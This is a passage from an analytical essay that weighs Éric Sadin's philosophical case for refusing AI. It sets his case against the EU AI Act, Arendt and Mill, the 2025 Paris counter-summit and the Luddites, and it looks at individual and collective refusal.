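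This is what Sadin would predict, but the Commission also had a practical reason: the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply weren't ready. Standards bodies are themselves open to pressure. In slides headed "Regulation is not the solution!", in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence & Large Scale Machine Learning*, Ganascia (2022) pointed to the lobbyists from big technology companies who sit on these bodies.

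Yet the amendment that gave the industry more time also added a prohibition. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, which the Commission published that month.

How much these bans weaken Sadin's case depends on who loses money from them. Hardly anyone respectable defends nudification apps, so even a legislature devoted to the AI economy could ban them without giving up much. The ban on using AI to read emotions at work is stronger evidence against him, because companies were already selling what it forbids. Tafani listed software that claimed to recognise emotions from faces, some of it marketed to schools.

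Judges have sometimes gone further than legislators. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and lenders used to argue that a credit score only informed a decision the bank then made. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court's reasoning closely resembles Sadin's distinction between an exact statement and a truth that calls for action, although it rests on data protection, which he considers a distraction from the real problem.

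The Act may also legitimize what it permits, and it is easier to see how than with any charter. A high-risk system that meets the Act's conditions carries the CE mark, the same conformity mark found on toys in Europe, and its buyers can show the mark to anyone who objects.

### A company that slows itself down

A company can also restrain itself without a charter, a committee or a law. An AI developer might, for example, delay training its next model by six weeks to make it more secure and less likely to misbehave. The developer would lose something by waiting, but the delay would hardly affect AI development overall if rivals kept going, and customers could keep using existing models.

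Delaying a model's release for safety might also help the developer's reputation, since buyers may trust the model more, but this is a guess. Such a delay concerns when the model will be safe enough to sell, whereas Sadin's objection would apply equally to a perfectly secure model that did what its developers intended.

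## Refusal and public deliberation as Sadin's alternative

When an AI developer delays its own model, the developer still makes the decision. Sadin wants the people who will live with the system to make that decision, and he calls this politics. He means that people choose together without knowing how things will turn out, so they have to contradict one another and deliberate before they commit themselves. He considers voting only a small part of politics.

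### Choosing without being sure

Sadin fears that AI makes political questions look like technical ones, as if a town could decide whether to build a bridge the way engineers calculate how much weight it will bear. Sébastien Navarro quotes a passage on this from the 2018 book in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, a review published by À contretemps in January 2026. In the passage, Sadin traces the appeal of AI to people's anxiety about constantly having to make decisions that may be wrong. A system that seems to identify the best course removes this burden, and with it the reason to deliberate, which Sadin calls organising "the end of politics".

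Sutherland describes a comparison in the same book with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In Hobbes's social contract, people give up private violence to a sovereign in exchange for peace. Sadin argues that AI takes over reasoning about common affairs, without people's consent and with no way for them to object. (Nobody signed Hobbes's contract either.)

Sadin sees the speed at which companies release AI as a political problem because deliberation takes time. In the introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, he asks whether people at every level of society began to reflect and act on 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT launched. He answers that the new tools instead blended into everyday life at once. He thinks delay matters because people never regain the abilities they give up, except at the margins, among groups fiercely determined to recover them. He told Libération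 in October 2025 that people had two or three years left to insist on a say, after which it would be too late for good.

The claim that nothing comes back is doubtful. Sadin supports it with the decline of craft work since the Industrial Revolution, but societies sometimes reverse their choices. In 2023, for example, Sweden's government started putting money back into printed schoolbooks after years of favouring screens. The claim also undermines Sadin's call to action. The reviewer for À contretemps senses that he no longer really believes in his demands, and cites this passage. Sadin was more confident in 2018, when he wrote that every movement that scorns freedom had eventually run into "headwinds".

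### Judgement and other people

Sadin takes the idea that judgement is a political faculty from the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt, who developed it from Immanuel Kant's account of taste. For Arendt, a person judges when no rule settles a case and they form a view of it partly by imagining how it looks to others.

Suppose a baker applies for a loan after a bad year spent nursing her mother. A credit-scoring system compares her figures with those of earlier borrowers. A loan officer has to decide whether that year should count against her, and may have to defend the decision to a colleague. If loan officers stop making and defending such judgments, they lose practice at a skill they also need as citizens, which is presumably why Sadin considers the loss political.

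Arendt's essay "Truth and Politics" (1967) partly supports Sadin's worry about machines that state truths. She wrote that truth has a despotic side because it ends debate, but she also insisted that opinions must be based on facts. Doctors who let software read a scan, and then argue about whether to operate on a frail man of 85, are still judging in her sense. Her argument counts against using a score to end the discussion, but it allows a machine that gives people better facts to argue about.

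Arendt could also help Sadin answer an objection from Sutherland. Because Sadin's ideal of autonomy is unreachable, Sutherland argues, no act of refusal could ever satisfy him, and his followers can only go on purifying themselves of technology. Sadin invites this objection when he writes of people as masters of their destinies. Arendt thought that people who act among others never fully control what comes of it. By her standard, Sadin would only have to ask whether a particular system leaves people more or less able to judge together, a question a hospital or a bank could answer.

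### From testimony to secession

In articles and interviews from 2018 to 2020, Sadin made fairly modest proposals. He wanted people to contradict the industry's claims about its products and collect testimony from the workplaces, schools and hospitals that use them. He also wanted people to reject systems that violate their integrity and dignity, and to build other ways of living. The testimony is the most useful part for deliberation, since a nurse may know things about a hospital's software that the company selling it does not.

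Contradicting the industry only helps if the contradiction is accurate. Febbro wrote in the introduction to the 2020 interview with Sadin, which IHU republished, that the pandemic had undermined all the talk of new technologies' usefulness, since they had not even helped identify the virus. But Chinese scientists had identified it within weeks by sequencing its genome, which takes a good deal of computing.

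In his 2018 book, Sadin warns against answering Silicon Valley's utopia with another one. He recommends "a multitude of concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts", in Sutherland's translation. Nearly all of these are refusals, in fields such as work, education and law, and they take place outside representative politics. Sutherland admires the insistence on sustained action, but objects that Sadin doesn't explain how individual gestures add up to anything. He cites David Forest, who wrote in 2019 that Sadin leaves everyone to run their own affairs and so comes close to the anti-political talk of the big technology companies.

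*Faire sécession* (2021) partly answers Forest. Yaccar (2023), writing about the Spanish edition in Página/12, reports that Sadin thinks people have reduced politics to voting and venting on social media. In his view, movements such as Occupy Wall Street and France's Yellow Vests began in hope and ended in disappointment. He wants a "culture of rejection" and what he calls institutionalising the alternative. Public money would support collectives in education, health, culture and craft production that help people develop, treat one another fairly and respect nature. He rejects a universal basic income, which he sees as alms from a state playing God the Father.

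In *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d’Éric Sadin* (2023), a review from Québec, Maxime Ouellet compares these collectives to France's ZADs, the "zones to defend" that activists occupy to block building projects. The best-known ZAD shows that refusal can succeed, but also that it can conflict with a public vote. Activists occupied the site of a planned airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes, for years, and the government dropped the project in January 2018, although 55% had supported the airport in a local vote in 2016.

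Ouellet approves of many of Sadin's individual proposals but doubts they would achieve anything. Sadin's previous book had described people so absorbed in themselves that they no longer shared a common world, and Ouellet asks how people who have already withdrawn from society could rebuild it. He finds no discussion of social classes in the book and no account of what happens when the collectives disagree. He also thinks only the nation state is strong enough to confront global technology companies.

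His point about the state is the most damaging, because Sadin distrusts regulation but his own plan depends on the state. A parliament would have to fund the collectives and pass the tax that Sadin suggests on financial transactions and on the profits of large companies, starting with the digital giants.

The plan also lacks a place for the public to deliberate. The obvious candidate is a citizens' assembly, whose members are drawn by lot and hear evidence before they decide. According to Ouellet, Sadin dismisses such assemblies along with the rest of the reformist programme that became popular after Covid. He may have had reason to, since President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter" and then weakened many of them. But Sadin's collectives would deliberate about their own projects, so it is unclear who would deliberate about a system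 that affects everybody.

### The counter-summit of February 2025

Sadin tried out his method in Paris on 10 February 2025. While the French government hosted a world summit on AI at the Grand Palais, he held a counter-summit, "For a humanism of our time", about 400 metres away at the Théâtre de la Concorde. He organised it with the journalists' union SNJ, represented by Éric Barbier of the newspaper L'Est Républicain. In January, Nouvel Hay (2025) had announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing artists, actors and makers of animated films, and said that the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, would attend. In *Sommet IA : la culture au second plan*, a report for an art-world daily, Pillaudin (2025) counted about thirty participants.

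The programme had seven themes: environment, education, public services, writing, information, images and voice. The last four belong to the media and the arts, and hospitals had no theme of their own. Pillaudin reports that speakers warned of a "forced march" to bring AI into the cultural industries and of job losses in comics, animation, film and music. The actor Vincent Elbaz said that scripts partly written by ChatGPT were circulating, and acknowledged that he acts in films that use AI for some scenes. Sadin had wanted this kind of testimony, which also showed how hard it is to refuse AI when your next job depends on other people's choices.

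The speakers' allies had somewhat different aims from Sadin's. In a statement issued that day, Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), a grouping of artists' and authors' unions, supported a serious democratic debate and opposed the plundering of works, insecure employment and cultural impoverishment. Nineteen organisations signed it, including associations of translators, screenwriters, composers and photographers. The statement did not call for a ban. A law making AI companies pay for the works they use would meet the complaint about plundering and leave the tools in place, but Sadin would object to the tools even if every author had been paid.

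At the Grand Palais, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, most of it from international funds. The counter-summit had no comparable decision-making power. Sadin told Libération that the day had been intense and drawn a crowd, and that the event was the first of its kind in the world, but that afterwards the soufflé collapsed. Three days before the event, a group of French civil society organisations had launched a separate coalition to resist the mass deployment of AI. Its manifesto, Hiatus' *Pour résister à l’IA et son monde !* (2025), refuses to accept the spread of AI as inevitable.

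### Seven demands and the Luddites

Sadin said he ended *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* with a practical guide to action because of the loss of momentum. The guide contains seven demands that he considers non-negotiable and seven types of action. He didn't list them for *Libération*, but he said their purpose was to get people to stop watching passively and take part in the affairs that concern them.

Workers find it hard to take part in their employer's decisions without a law behind them. French law requires employers to consult their works councils before introducing new technology. On 14 February 2025, four days after the counter-summit, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend some new AI tools because it had started using them before its works council had finished giving its opinion. That opinion doesn't bind the employer, so the ruling only gave the staff more time to deliberate,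 which Sadin says people lack.

L'échappée announced the book with a final chapter called "For a Luddism of our time". The 2026 Spanish edition has no such chapter, and its conclusion is called "Our conscience in actions". But Sadin had already hoped to revive the spirit of the Luddites in *Faire sécession*. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. According to a 2016 book review in La Vie des idées, they were reacting to mechanisation and the low-skilled work it favoured, and did not reject progress on principle.

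This makes the Luddites a better model for Sadin than their reputation suggests, but a discouraging one. Some textile workers had first petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws protecting their trades. Parliament repealed the laws on wool in 1809, and in 1812 it made breaking stocking frames a capital crime. The comparison also fails in one important way, because the Luddites fought machines that employers had brought in against their wishes, whereas many people started using ChatGPT because they liked it.

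### When people want the tool

Hundreds of millions of people use generative AI, and a refusal that applied to everyone would override their choice. Sadin replies that popularity proves nothing. He blames utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, for teaching people that anything that benefits the majority is good, regardless of its other consequences.

Sadin is wrong to treat Mill as an opponent, because Mill made much the same argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that people exercise judgement only by making choices. He imagined automatons that could build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and thought that exchanging human beings for them would be a considerable loss. But Mill also concluded that nobody may force adults to do something merely for their own good. Sadin accepts something like Mill's premise and would still welcome a ban, so he needs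 to show either that people who use ChatGPT harm others or that their consent doesn't count.

His position on consent has shifted. In 2018 he described AI as taking power over people without asking them. In the introduction to the later book, he writes that people at first tolerated the loss of their abilities to survive. He says they had come to accept it by the early twentieth century, with consent that was "both conscious and unconscious", and have since lived under a tacit contract that trades abilities for comfort. He told Libération that it is childish to point only at the "big bad wolves" of the technology industry, when users belong to the coalition that sustains AI. Assigning users part of the blame makes it harder to call a ban democratic.

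It also partly answers Ramón Besonías, a Spanish teacher who objects in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round* (2026) that Sadin reduces people to passive victims. Sadin does nearly the opposite when he blames them, because blame assumes they had a choice. Besonías makes a stronger point about the benefits of technical progress, suggesting that without it, a Sadin born into a working-class family might now be spending twelve hours a day down a mine. Sadin does mention better housing, paid holidays and public services, but mainly as what people received in exchange for giving up their abilities. Someone who no longer works in a mine has also gained time and strength to use those abilities.

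In 2026 Sadin increasingly appealed to individuals. Visiting Buenos Aires in November, he told the newspaper Perfil (2026) that nobody can be an anti-capitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. He also criticised President Javier Milei's project of an "agentic state", presumably one in which AI agents do much of the administration. The comparison with flying shows a weakness in individual refusal. Someone who doesn't fly may cut emissions a little whatever others do, but a translator who gives up AI still has to compete on price with translators who use it. She keeps her skills in practice, but her clients may not care. For her refusal to last, she needs a union agreement, a law or customers who will pay more.

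Sadin has a stronger case about children. In an interview with Fernández Irusta (2026) for the Argentine daily La Nación, he said that a generation of adults is abandoning its children to generative AI. He had already complained to Libération that crowds of pupils were giving up writing, which helps to form thought. Mill excluded children from his rule against forcing people for their own good, and adults already decide what happens in a classroom. A school that refuses AI therefore overrules nobody who has a right to choose. But the facts are disputed even here. Besonías reports that the teenagers he teaches are selective rather than stupid, and that a pupil who was absorbed in his phone a few hours earlier will set to work if a lesson gives him a reason to.
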